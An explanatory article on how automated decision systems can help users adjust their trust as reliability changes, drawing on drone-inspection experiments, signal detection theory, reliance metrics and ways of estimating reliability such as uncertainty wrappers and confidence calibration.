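# Adaptive trust calibration: how automated decision systems can signal changing reliability to users

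## Why trust must follow a system's changing reliability

Adaptive trust calibration is the practice of helping people adjust how much they rely on an automated system as the quality of its decisions changes. It belongs to human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns tasks that either the machine or the person could do, such as holding a plane on course or finding a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Few such systems work equally well in all conditions. A person who has learned to rely on a system in good conditions must rely on it less when conditions worsen, and more again when they improve.

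In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people steer a simulated drone along a route of checkpoints to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between two buttons. "Auto" left the judgment to the drone and took about 10 seconds. "Manual" showed a photograph of the road, which the participant searched for potholes, and took about 15 seconds. The drone was right 90% of the time in fine weather, but only 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began and darkened the picture. Participants had learned beforehand that people inspecting by eye get about 75% right. Their best strategy was therefore to use Auto until the storm and then switch to Manual, which required them to notice that the drone had become less reliable.

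Cars raise the same problem with more at stake. Tesla's driver assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog and dust impair it. A monitoring function is supposed to alert the driver when that happens. The US road safety regulator has stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million of these vehicles after nine incidents in which the function registered the impairment too late. One of the incidents killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes findings that, in the crashes the regulator reviewed, any alert came only immediately before impact. The case shows how little time a driver may have to adjust when no signal comes, but it doesn't prove that trust was misplaced, because nobody measured how much those drivers trusted their cars.

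### Trust, reliance and calibration

A system's reliability is the probability that its decision on a task is correct under current conditions. The drone therefore has two reliabilities, one for each kind of weather. User capability is the probability that the user, working without the system, would make the correct decision under the same conditions.

Trust is harder to define. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Okamura and Yamada narrowed this to a quantity, the user's estimate of the system's reliability. Their version leaves out the emotional side of trust, which Lee and See thought central, but researchers can compare it directly with the system's actual reliability.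 Reliance is the observable choice to use or follow the system instead of doing the task oneself. In the drone task, users rely on the system by pressing the Auto button.

Trust calibration means both the match between users' trust and a system's reliability and the process of restoring that match after either changes. In 1987, Muir proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids, and in 1994 Lee and Moray described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. The term was used inconsistently from early on. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that Bauhs and Cooke, also in 1994, used it for the relation between a system's reliability and the user's reliance on it. Lee and See introduced the graph usually used to illustrate calibration,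 which plots trust against capability and shows calibrated trust along the diagonal.

Over-trust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds what the system's reliability warrants. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust lies below the diagonal, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

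Trust usually guides reliance, so people easily confuse the two. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on calibration and noted that most studies do not explicitly separate them. But people may rely on a system less or more than their trust in it would suggest. An operator who fully trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because there is no time to engage it. Conversely, Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, cites a finding by Biros and colleagues that users relied on a decision aid more when their workload was high, regardless of how much they trusted it.

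Errors can also cause users' stated trust to differ from their reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants' reliance on an AI adviser fell less than their stated trust after it made mistakes. The evidence is thin, since this was the only one of the six studies in the review that introduced errors on purpose. Still, it suggests that questionnaires alone are a poor way to judge a signal, because users may report trusting a system less and keep following it. Button presses are also ambiguous. The drone task had a time limit and Auto was the faster option, so a user who pressed it in the storm may have over-trusted the drone or may just have been in a hurry.

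### What an average hides

Suppose a quarter of the drone's checkpoints are in storms. Its overall reliability is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, but it is not 80% reliable at any individual checkpoint. A user who trusts the drone at 80% under-trusts it by 10 percentage points in fine weather and over-trusts it by 30 in a storm.

The average is also a poor guide to action. Suppose a user gets 75% right by eye in any weather. Comparing that with the system's 80% average, the user would always press Auto and get 80% right. Choosing by the weather would yield 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 75%, or a little over 86%. A user who gets 85% right by eye would instead inspect everything by hand and get 85% right, when choosing by the weather would yield nearly 89%. Relying on the average therefore leads the first user to over-rely on the system and the second to under-rely on it.

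The average also changes with the weather. In a month when half the checkpoints occur during storms, it drops to 70%, although the drone has not changed. A test result of 80% therefore reflects the weather during the test as much as the quality of the drone.

Lee and See named two qualities that a user's trust needs beyond being correct on average, resolution and temporal specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone whose trust slips from 85% to 75% while reliability falls from 90% to 50% has poor resolution. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The evidence suggests that trust lags behind these changes. Lee and Moray found that a fault's strongest effect on operators' trust is immediate and that the rest spreads over time along an exponential curve. Their time-series equation accounted for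 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

A simple version of such a curve shows how a lag in trust can lead a user to choose the wrong mode. Suppose a user closes one fifth of the gap between trust and reliability at each checkpoint (an invented rate), so that new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (reliability − old trust). Trust of 90% at the start of the storm falls to 82%, then about 76%, then about 70%. If the user's own capability is 75%, Auto looks like the better choice for the first three checkpoints of the storm. If the storm ends then, the user will switch to Manual just as the drone becomes reliable again. Lee and See warned of this pattern, in which a delay in trust makes reliance unstable.

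### How a habit keeps itself going

That arithmetic holds only if the user sees how well the drone performs at every checkpoint, and often the user does not. In Okamura and Yamada's task, the automatic result appears only after the user presses the Auto button. A user who has settled on Manual sees none of the drone's results, so they cannot learn from them that its reliability has risen from 50% to 90%. A user who has settled on Auto sees the drone's result beside a road image for three seconds but isn't told whether it was right, and never finds out how well they would have done by eye in the storm.

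Okamura and Yamada describe a dilemma in which users recalibrate their trust only in response to new evidence, but get no new evidence until they change what they are doing. Lee and See had found the same loop in earlier research on industrial automation. Operators do not use a controller they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. Operators who trust a controller highly check it less often, and their trust may keep rising despite occasional faults. A small difference in initial trust can therefore move one person toward fully automatic control and another toward fully manual control.

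Lee and See cite work by Fox and Boehm-Davis showing that trust is also more resilient when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. The drone's storm comes after a spell of good results, so trust in the drone would be slow to fall.

How persistent the habit is depends on what the system does. When software highlights possible targets on a screen, users who ignore its suggestions can still compare them with the raw image. But users can see how a pump controller behaves only while it is running the pump. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after an automatic controller improves, since operators who have switched to manual control cannot see the improvement. A pothole-detecting drone could avoid this problem by displaying its own result after each manual inspection, so that users who habitually inspect manually could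 still see how well it performs.

### Hits, misses and the base rate

A figure such as "90% right" also counts all errors the same, though a missed pothole may wreck a wheel while a false report sends a repair crew on a wasted trip. Signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks out signals from noise, distinguishes these two kinds of error. The table applies it to 100 checkpoints, 30 of which have potholes, assuming the drone is equally likely to err on damaged and sound road.

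| Automatic verdict | Pothole present (30) | No pothole (70) |
|---|---|---|
| "Pothole" | Hits: 27 in fine weather, 15 in a storm | False alarms: 7 in fine weather, 35 in a storm |
| "No pothole" | Misses: 3 in fine weather, 15 in a storm | Correct rejections: 63 in fine weather, 35 in a storm |

The base rate is the share of checkpoints that have potholes, which is 30% in this example and in Okamura and Yamada's design. Readers need it to interpret any accuracy figure. An inspector who answered "no pothole" every time without looking would be right at 70% of checkpoints, which is much more accurate than the drone in a storm, but would find no potholes.

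The base rate also affects how likely a report is to be true. In fine weather, 27 of the drone's 34 pothole reports are true, or 79%. In the storm, 15 of 50 are true, or 30%, the same as the base rate, so the user learns nothing from a report. If only 3 checkpoints in 100 had potholes, the same drone in fine weather would still be right 90% of the time, but only about 22% of its pothole reports would be true.

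Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well an observer tells damaged road from sound road, whatever the observer's readiness to say "pothole". One pictures the evidence from the two kinds of road as two overlapping bell curves; d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate to positions on the standard normal curve (z-scores) and subtracts:

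d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

In fine weather the table gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. In the storm the two rates are equal, so d′ is zero. If an engineer sets the fine-weather drone to report potholes on weaker evidence, misses fall from 3 to about 1, false alarms rise from 7 to about 19, and accuracy drops from 90% to about 80%. Sensitivity (d′) is still 2.56, because the drone distinguishes the two kinds of road as well as it did before.

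Okamura and Yamada give d′ values of 1.8 for their drone in fine weather and 0.1 in the storm. The first value seems inconsistent with 90% accuracy, since by the standard formula a detector with a d′ of 1.8 can reach at most about 84% at this base rate. They don't show their calculation. The steep fall between the two values is safer to use than either number.

### Three kinds of signal

Designers have three main ways to tell a user that reliability has changed. One is a reliability display, which always shows how reliable the system is now. In the drone task, it sits at the bottom left of the screen. Because the display works whether or not the user relies on the drone, it can help the user break the habit, but only if they read it and act on it. Okamura and Yamada's participants who had only the display did not significantly change their choices when the storm came.

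Outcome feedback tells the user whether a decision was correct after it has been made. This requires knowing the correct answer, which a drone working from images alone usually can't supply immediately. Okamura and Yamada therefore withheld outcome feedback.

A trust calibration cue is a prompt that appears only when the user's reliance looks misplaced. One such cue was a balloon beside an Auto button with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." To time a cue well, the designer needs to estimate both the user's capability and the system's reliability.

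## Setting the target: when a user should rely on the system, and how to measure it

Designers can judge a signal only against a target, which is the choice the user should have made under the conditions at the time. If only the number of correct decisions matters, the user should rely on the system when its reliability exceeds their own capability, and otherwise do the task by hand. When the drone is correct 90% of the time and the user 75%, inspecting 100 fine-weather checkpoints manually gives 15 fewer correct answers than relying on the drone. If the drone's reliability is 50%, relying on it for 100 checkpoints gives 25 fewer correct answers than manual inspection.

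### Time and effort

Manual inspection is also slower, by 5 seconds in the drone task. Let R be the system's reliability, H the user's capability, V the value of a correct inspection over an incorrect one, and c the cost of a second. On average, the two buttons are worth:

Auto: R × V − 10c

Manual: H × V − 15c

Auto is the better choice when the drone's reliability, R, is above the break-even point of H − 5c/V, where H is the user's capability, c is the cost of a second and V is the value of a correct inspection. If a correct inspection is worth $10 and a second costs 10 cents, the break-even for a user who gets 75% right is 70%, so this user should choose Auto even if the drone is right only 72% of the time. If a second costs 60 cents, the break-even falls to 45%, and Auto is the right choice even in the storm.

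In the first drone experiment, Okamura and Yamada gave participants 510 seconds for 22 checkpoints and expected each flight between checkpoints to take 10 seconds. By those timings, a participant who pressed Auto for the six fine-weather checkpoints and Manual for the 16 in the storm would have needed 520 seconds, 10 more than the limit. So pressing Auto once or twice in the storm was not a mistake.

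In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive the same rule for a person who can either accept an AI recommendation or solve the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem alone subtracts λ. The person should accept if the system's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's own accuracy. Here 1 + β is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong decision, so it corresponds to V. In their example, a person who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, should still accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. Raising β to 9 moves that threshold to 95%. The derivation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every item and that the system's stated confidence is correct.

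Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, conclude from this formula that a fully informed, rational person will sometimes follow a system that is less accurate than they are, because overriding it isn't worth the effort. They call this a misalignment of incentives. Whether it counts as over-reliance depends on whose burden is counted. A road authority that pays for its inspectors' time may welcome the saving. If the only burden is tedium, the authority would put the break-even at 75%, while the inspector would put it lower. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers reached by hand, equal to the effort cost divided by the person's chance of success. For an effort cost of 50 cents and a 75% chance of success, the bonus is about 67 cents.

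Social pressure can also make users rely on a system too little. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluator marks down visible reliance on AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the penalty matters as much to the worker as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. A worker who is 85% sure of their own answer will then keep it, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be correct.

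### When one kind of error costs more

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* compares humans and automation by expected value, which depends on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the consequences of each kind of error, and the prior probability of a failure. By this measure, the less accurate of the two can be the better choice.

In fine weather, the drone misses 3 potholes and raises 7 false alarms per 100 checkpoints, 30 of which have potholes. A cautious inspector who reports anything suspicious misses 1 pothole and raises 24 false alarms, and so is right 75% of the time. If a missed pothole costs k times as much as a needless crew trip, the drone's errors cost as much as 3k + 7 trips and the inspector's as much as k + 24. The inspector's errors cost less once k exceeds 8.5. At k = 10, the totals are 37 and 34, so the inspector is the better choice despite being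 15 percentage points less accurate. On a road with only 3 potholes per 100 checkpoints, k would have to exceed about 118, because there are so few potholes to miss.

Users who see the system's verdict before deciding whether to check it can treat positive and negative verdicts differently. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a simulation with a separate acceptance threshold for each. The fine-weather drone is right in 95% of its "no pothole" verdicts and 79% of its "pothole" verdicts. At k = 10, however, accepting a "no pothole" verdict carries an expected loss of 0.45 crew trips, against 0.21 for a "pothole" verdict. A user who has time to check only some verdicts may therefore do better to check the "no pothole" ones, even though they are more often right.

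### A weight on capability, and expected utility

Okamura and Yamada noted that people also use automation to save time or reduce their workload. They suggested multiplying user capability by a factor, γ, before comparing it with reliability. A γ below 1 favors Auto, for example when the user wants to continue a second task, and a γ above 1 favors Manual. They proposed finding γ through experiments in which people do two tasks at once, but did not use it in their own study.

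A multiplier is an awkward way to represent a fixed cost. To match the break-even rule above, γ must equal 1 − 5c/(V × H). If each second costs 10 cents and each correct inspection is worth $10, γ is 0.93 for a user who is right 75% of the time but 0.90 for one who is right 50% of the time. A designer who measured γ on skilled inspectors would set it too high for novices, and would need a new value whenever the weather changed the users' capability.

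Okamura's thesis offers a more general version. Each option is scored by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its utility (how desirable it is) and summing the results. The user should choose the option with the highest total. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, this reduces to comparing reliability with capability. In Okamura's driving examples, someone who enjoys driving assigns a higher utility to doing it manually. Someone who wants to text has an extra option, texting while the car drives, which has four outcomes because each task may succeed or fail.

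The same reasoning applies to the drone. Suppose the drone is right 70% of the time and the user is right 75% of the time. While the drone works, the user can attempt paperwork worth a tenth of a correct inspection, with an 80% chance of finishing it. If the two values add, Auto is worth 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.78, and Manual is worth 0.75.

Another of Okamura's examples is less convincing. To represent a zone where the law forbids automated driving, he sets the utility of every automated outcome to zero. But if a safe trip is worth 1, a crash is worth −100, and the driver crashes on 2% of trips, manual driving has an expected utility of about −1, so the formula selects the forbidden mode. Removing the automated option would represent the ban better. Okamura did not test the extension. It also makes behavior harder to interpret, because once users weigh time and enjoyment, pressing Auto no longer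 shows that they think the system is better at the task.

### Trust against self-confidence

Users don't know their true capability. They act on self-confidence, their own estimate of it. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators' use of automatic control closely followed the difference between their trust and their self-confidence. According to Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, many later models rest on this "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis: people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Lee and Moray's own equation adds two other influences, habit and personal inclination:

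automatic share now = φ × previous automatic share + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + noise

Here φ, A₁ and A₂ are weights researchers estimate from the data. A 2006 model by Gao and Lee instead treats the difference as a preference that shifts gradually with new evidence, and the user switches modes only when the preference crosses a threshold. Suppose the preference lags behind the storm as trust did in the earlier example, closing a fifth of the gap at each checkpoint. A user who switches as soon as the preference turns against Auto will switch after three checkpoints, while one who needs a 10-point margin will switch after five. Two users with identical trust may therefore adjust their reliance at different speeds.

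If the hypothesis is right, users need an accurate view of their own performance as well as accurate trust in the drone. Suppose a user inspecting by eye is right 75% of the time. If they know the drone is 90% reliable but believe they would get 95% right themselves, they will inspect manually and lose 15 correct answers per 100. If they know the drone is 50% reliable in the storm but put their own accuracy at 40%, they will press Auto and lose 25. A reliability display cannot correct either mistake, because the user already knows the drone's reliability and needs to learn about their own performance.

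Experiments suggest that self-confidence affects how much people rely on AI advice. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), unsure participants accepted 39.8% of recommendations from an AI with a stated accuracy of 51%, while confident participants accepted only 16% from one with a stated accuracy of 80%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that feedback doesn't remove the effect, since a consistently unhelpful model still swayed participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers.

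But the simple subtraction doesn't always predict behavior. In a quality-control task, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) found that reliance rose with trust but was unrelated to self-confidence. Williams and colleagues also cite a suggestion that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. Designers should therefore measure self-confidence separately rather than infer it from which button a user presses.

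### When user and system could do better together

Using only the system or only the user for every task loses accuracy if they make mistakes on different items. Suppose the drone is right 95% of the time on plain asphalt and 65% on patched asphalt, and the route has equal amounts of each. Its overall reliability is 80%. A user who gets 75% right on both surfaces could leave the plain asphalt to the drone and inspect the patches by hand. Together they would get 85% right, more than either alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes this using a switch-point, the level of stated confidence at which the system is as accurate as the user. The user should accept the system's answer above that level and keep their own below it.

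*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that considering an aid's advice helps only if users can recognize the contexts in which the aid or they themselves are likely to be wrong. Otherwise, they would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it.

In signal detection theory, if the user and system gather independent evidence, and the user can judge exactly how strong each side's evidence is, their combined sensitivity (d′) is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A user who is right 75% of the time, and errs equally often on damaged and sound road, has a d′ of 1.35. Combining this with the drone's fine-weather d′ of 2.56 gives 2.90, which raises accuracy from the drone's 90% to about 93%. Two equal partners with a d′ of 1.35 would gain more, going from 75% to about 83%.

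A drone that reports only "pothole" or "no pothole" conveys less information than this formula assumes. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that users can gain from such yes-or-no aids. They found that combining the user's judgment with the aid's output often adds little to what the better one achieves alone. Giving the aid the wrong weight can sharply reduce performance, so a valid aid may leave a skilled user worse off.

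Combining the drone's and the user's judgments is more attractive when one kind of error is worse than the other. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, reporting a pothole whenever either the drone or this user sees one would lower the fine-weather loss from the equivalent of 37 crew trips to about 30, if their errors are independent. However, this would require a manual inspection at every checkpoint.

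### Measuring recalibration

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying a system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it, though no single measure covers both.

The most direct measure is reliance in each condition. In the drone task, this is the manual rate, the share of checkpoints that users inspect by hand, calculated separately for fine weather and storms. Suppose half the checkpoints are in storms. A user who presses Auto in fine weather and Manual in storms has an overall manual rate of 50% and can expect to get 82.5% right. A user who chooses by tossing a coin has the same overall rate but can expect to get only 72.5% right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying too much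 or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell situations apart, which accounts for all of the coin-tosser's loss.

Even a separate rate for each condition hides individual differences. A manual rate of 50% in the storm could mean that half the users switched completely and the rest didn't switch at all, or that everyone went back and forth. The rate also doesn't show why users switched.

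When users receive advice on every item, researchers often record their answers before and after they see it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two ratios based on these answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user, initially wrong, adopts correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user, initially right, resists wrong advice. Neither ratio covers cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because it is unclear whether the user relied on the advice. Both ratios also depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, so someone who follows a 90% reliable system on an item it gets wrong is scored as over-reliant, though following it may have been the best choice available.

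The number of tasks until a user switches measures a delay that is lost in an average, but it depends heavily on what counts as a switch. Someone who presses Manual at random 15% of the time has a 62% chance of pressing it at least once in six checkpoints. Requiring two Manual choices in a row lowers the chance of a spurious switch to about 10%. Some users never switch before the test ends, and leaving them out makes the group look quicker to recalibrate than it was. Researchers should therefore report the share of all users who had switched by each checkpoint.

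To measure trust itself, researchers can ask users how reliable they think the system is and compare the answer with its true reliability. *Learning to Trust* (2026) groups trials by the AI's stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between the AI's accuracy and the share of trials in which participants believed it was right, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of trials in each group. The same method works with checkpoints grouped by weather. If 60% of checkpoints are in fine weather and 40% are in storms, and users estimate reliability at 85% in fine weather (true value 90%) and 75% in storms (true value 50%), the average gap is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 percentage points. Using absolute differences keeps over-trust in one condition from canceling under-trust in another, but the result doesn't show whether users trusted the system too much or too little.

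The size of the gap between perceived and actual reliability is a poor guide to its consequences. A user with 75% capability who thinks the fine-weather drone is 80% reliable is off by 10 points but still makes the right choice. A user's belief may also change without changing their behavior. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that leaves the user's stated belief unchanged, feedback that moves it too little, and feedback that moves it while reliance stays the same. Asking users what they believe can also interfere with the task, and Okamura and Yamada considered such self-reports too intrusive for applied settings.

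Finally, researchers can measure the accuracy or sensitivity of user and system together, which is what an employer ultimately cares about. But performance may improve because users got better at spotting potholes, with no change in trust. It may also stay flat even though users switched at the right moment, if they are no better than the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) relays a related objection, that good overall performance may come from users telling good advice from bad or simply from users and AI happening to agree.

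Short tests make sensitivity particularly unstable. Six checkpoints at a 30% base rate contain about two potholes, so a participant's hit rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%. The z-scores for 0 and 100% are infinite, so researchers must adjust those rates before calculating d′. Scoring each choice by the known reliability of the chosen mode, such as 50% for Auto in the storm, removes the effect of luck on individual items, but it requires a good estimate of each user's capability.

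### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, reliability has to rise as well as fall. In the first drone experiment it only fell, so a cue that merely made participants suspicious of the drone would have done well, because Manual was the right choice for the rest of the flight once it had fallen. Okamura's second experiment corrected this by having some participants fly through fine weather, a storm and fine weather again, and others through a storm, fine weather and another storm, with eight checkpoints in each period. Using both orders also helps to separate the effect of the weather from that of practice, since a gradual drift toward one button would look like recalibration in only one of the orders.

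The test also needs a control group that gets the same information except for the signal being tested. Okamura and Yamada's control group heard the same thunder and saw the same reliability display as the other participants, and lacked only the cue. If it had also lacked the display, the experiment could not have separated the effect of the cue from the effect of the information. A stricter design would add a group that receives the same number of cues at random times, to test whether the timing matters or any interruption has the same effect.

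Participants must also know how they will be scored. In Okamura's second experiment, they were told that their score would depend on completion time and correctness, but the instruction screen didn't show how much each would count. Without V and c, neither participants nor researchers can work out the break-even reliability.

The analysis must then compare the groups with each other. Okamura's second experiment tested changes in the manual rate within each group. This approach can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a cue works because the change is statistically significant in the cued group but not in the control group, which is a common error. Suppose the manual rate rises by 20 points with the cue and by 10 without it, each with a standard error of 8. Only the first rise is significant, but the difference between the two is 10 points with a standard error of about 11, which could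 easily be chance.

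## Estimating how reliable the system is now

Okamura and Yamada set the system's reliability themselves in their drone experiments, so nobody had to estimate it, and the on-screen indicator showed the matching level. Outside a simulator, the designer has to estimate reliability, and any error in the estimate carries over into the signal. Suppose the estimate stays at 90% in a storm that has cut reliability to 50%. A user who gets 75% right by eye will press Auto if they believe the display. A cue that appears only when the user's capability exceeds the estimate won't appear.

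Designers can estimate a system's current reliability from external conditions, from the model's confidence scores, or by checking whether its recent answers were correct. These methods fail in different circumstances, so designers will usually want more than one.

### Looking up the conditions

The simplest method is to look up the system's reliability in a table. Before deployment, engineers test the system in each kind of weather, light or sensor state they expect and record how often it is right. In operation, the system identifies the present conditions and uses the accuracy recorded for them.

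Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them in fog, rain and snow, and at night. The table gives the average precision of one detector, YOLO11m. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It is not the probability that a decision is correct, so a designer could not display it as reliability.

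| Conditions | Cars, buses, trucks and people | Cars only | Trucks only | Trucks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2,205 |
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 401 |
| Rain | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 553 |
| Snow | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 173 |
| Night | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 22 |

At night, this detector still finds 60% of cars but only 5 of the 22 trucks, a difference that a single figure for "night" would hide. However, 22 trucks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The clear scenes also came from a different image collection than the others, so some of the differences may be due to the cameras and streets rather than the weather.

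One way to decide how many tests each row needs comes from work on the "uncertainty wrapper", software that estimates a model's error rate from outside the model. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes, the wrapper takes readings such as those from a rain sensor, and a decision tree sorts them into groups of conditions with similar error rates. Engineers then estimate each group's error rate from representative data that they did not use to build the tree. For a traffic sign classifier, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) required at least 200 samples per group and calculated a limit on each group's error rate that holds with 99.9% confidence. If a system gets 180 of 200 samples right, its observed reliability is 90%, but such a limit guarantees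 only about 82%. Combining conditions also quickly raises the number of tests. Four kinds of weather, two of light and two of road surface make 16 groups, which need 3,200 labeled images.

A row can also be too broad. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested whether five small vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) could identify an object in photographs with simulated fog, measured as visibility in meters. One model was right 97% of the time at 62.5 meters, 74% at 15.6 meters and 38% at 7.8 meters. At 3.9 meters it was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. The paper also converted the five fog levels of a standard robustness test into meters of visibility. Even the thickest was equivalent to about 55 meters, where the models did nearly as well as on clear images. An engineer who used that test to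 fill in the "fog" row would enter a figure close to the clear-weather one, which would be far too high for thick fog. Recording conditions in physical units at least shows what range was tested.

The system must also identify the conditions it is operating in. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) studied the threshold that decides which of a detector's reports to keep, with the goal of missing no more than 20% of objects. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting the threshold separately for night scenes brought misses back within the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, so the miss rate alone would not show how much worse the detector performed at night. The method also required weather information while the detector was running, and the paper's weather estimators, which used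 only the camera, could not distinguish fog from other conditions. A separate visibility sensor would avoid estimating the weather from the same degraded image that the detector uses.

A table can't cover conditions that nobody tested, so the uncertainty wrapper has a second component, which *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) calls a scope model. It estimates the probability that the system is operating outside its intended range of use. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the drone is within that range, where its reliability is 90%. A designer who assumes that it is always wrong outside the range can still count on a reliability of 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. If the chance of being within range falls to 30%, the same calculation gives 27%, but that figure is low mainly because the designer doesn't know how the drone performs outside the range. It would then be more accurate to report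 the reliability as unknown than to give a number.

### The model's own confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Averaging its recent confidences then gives an estimate of its current reliability without the need to check any answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a widely used open-source monitoring method that works this way.

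The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, define it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

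Here is an invented example for the drone, with 100 checkpoints in each kind of weather and the same stated confidences in both.

| Average confidence in bin | Checkpoints | Right in fine weather | Right in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| 85% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 (50%) |
| 98% | 50 | 49 (98%) | 26 (52%) |

In fine weather the gaps are 5, 5 and 0 percentage points, and the error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 points. In the storm the gaps are 20, 35 and 46 points, and the error is 37.5 points. The average confidence is 87.5% in both conditions, so a display based on it would not change when the storm came.

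A system can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the fine-weather drone stated 90% at every checkpoint, its calibration error would be zero, but the user could not tell which answers to doubt. Researchers measure this separately with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A display of current reliability needs only an accurate average, but users deciding which answers to check need confidence to rank them correctly.

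Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose T using labeled data not used in training. For a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. With T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of that, 7 to 1, and the confidence falls to 87.5%. The verdict does not change. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Hekler and colleagues cut one model's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 this way.

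But no single value of T works in both fine weather and storms. The drone in the table needs a T close to 1 in fine weather. In the storm, it is right about half the time whatever its confidence, so T would have to be very large to bring every stated probability down to around 50%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments confirm that recalibrating on familiar data can worsen calibration on unfamiliar data. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the images, one model had a larger calibration error with temperature scaling than without it. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found the same effect in a model that identified dishes in photographs. The model was slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted T of 0.5 raised its confidence. This cut the calibration error on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised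 it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light, where the model was already far too confident.

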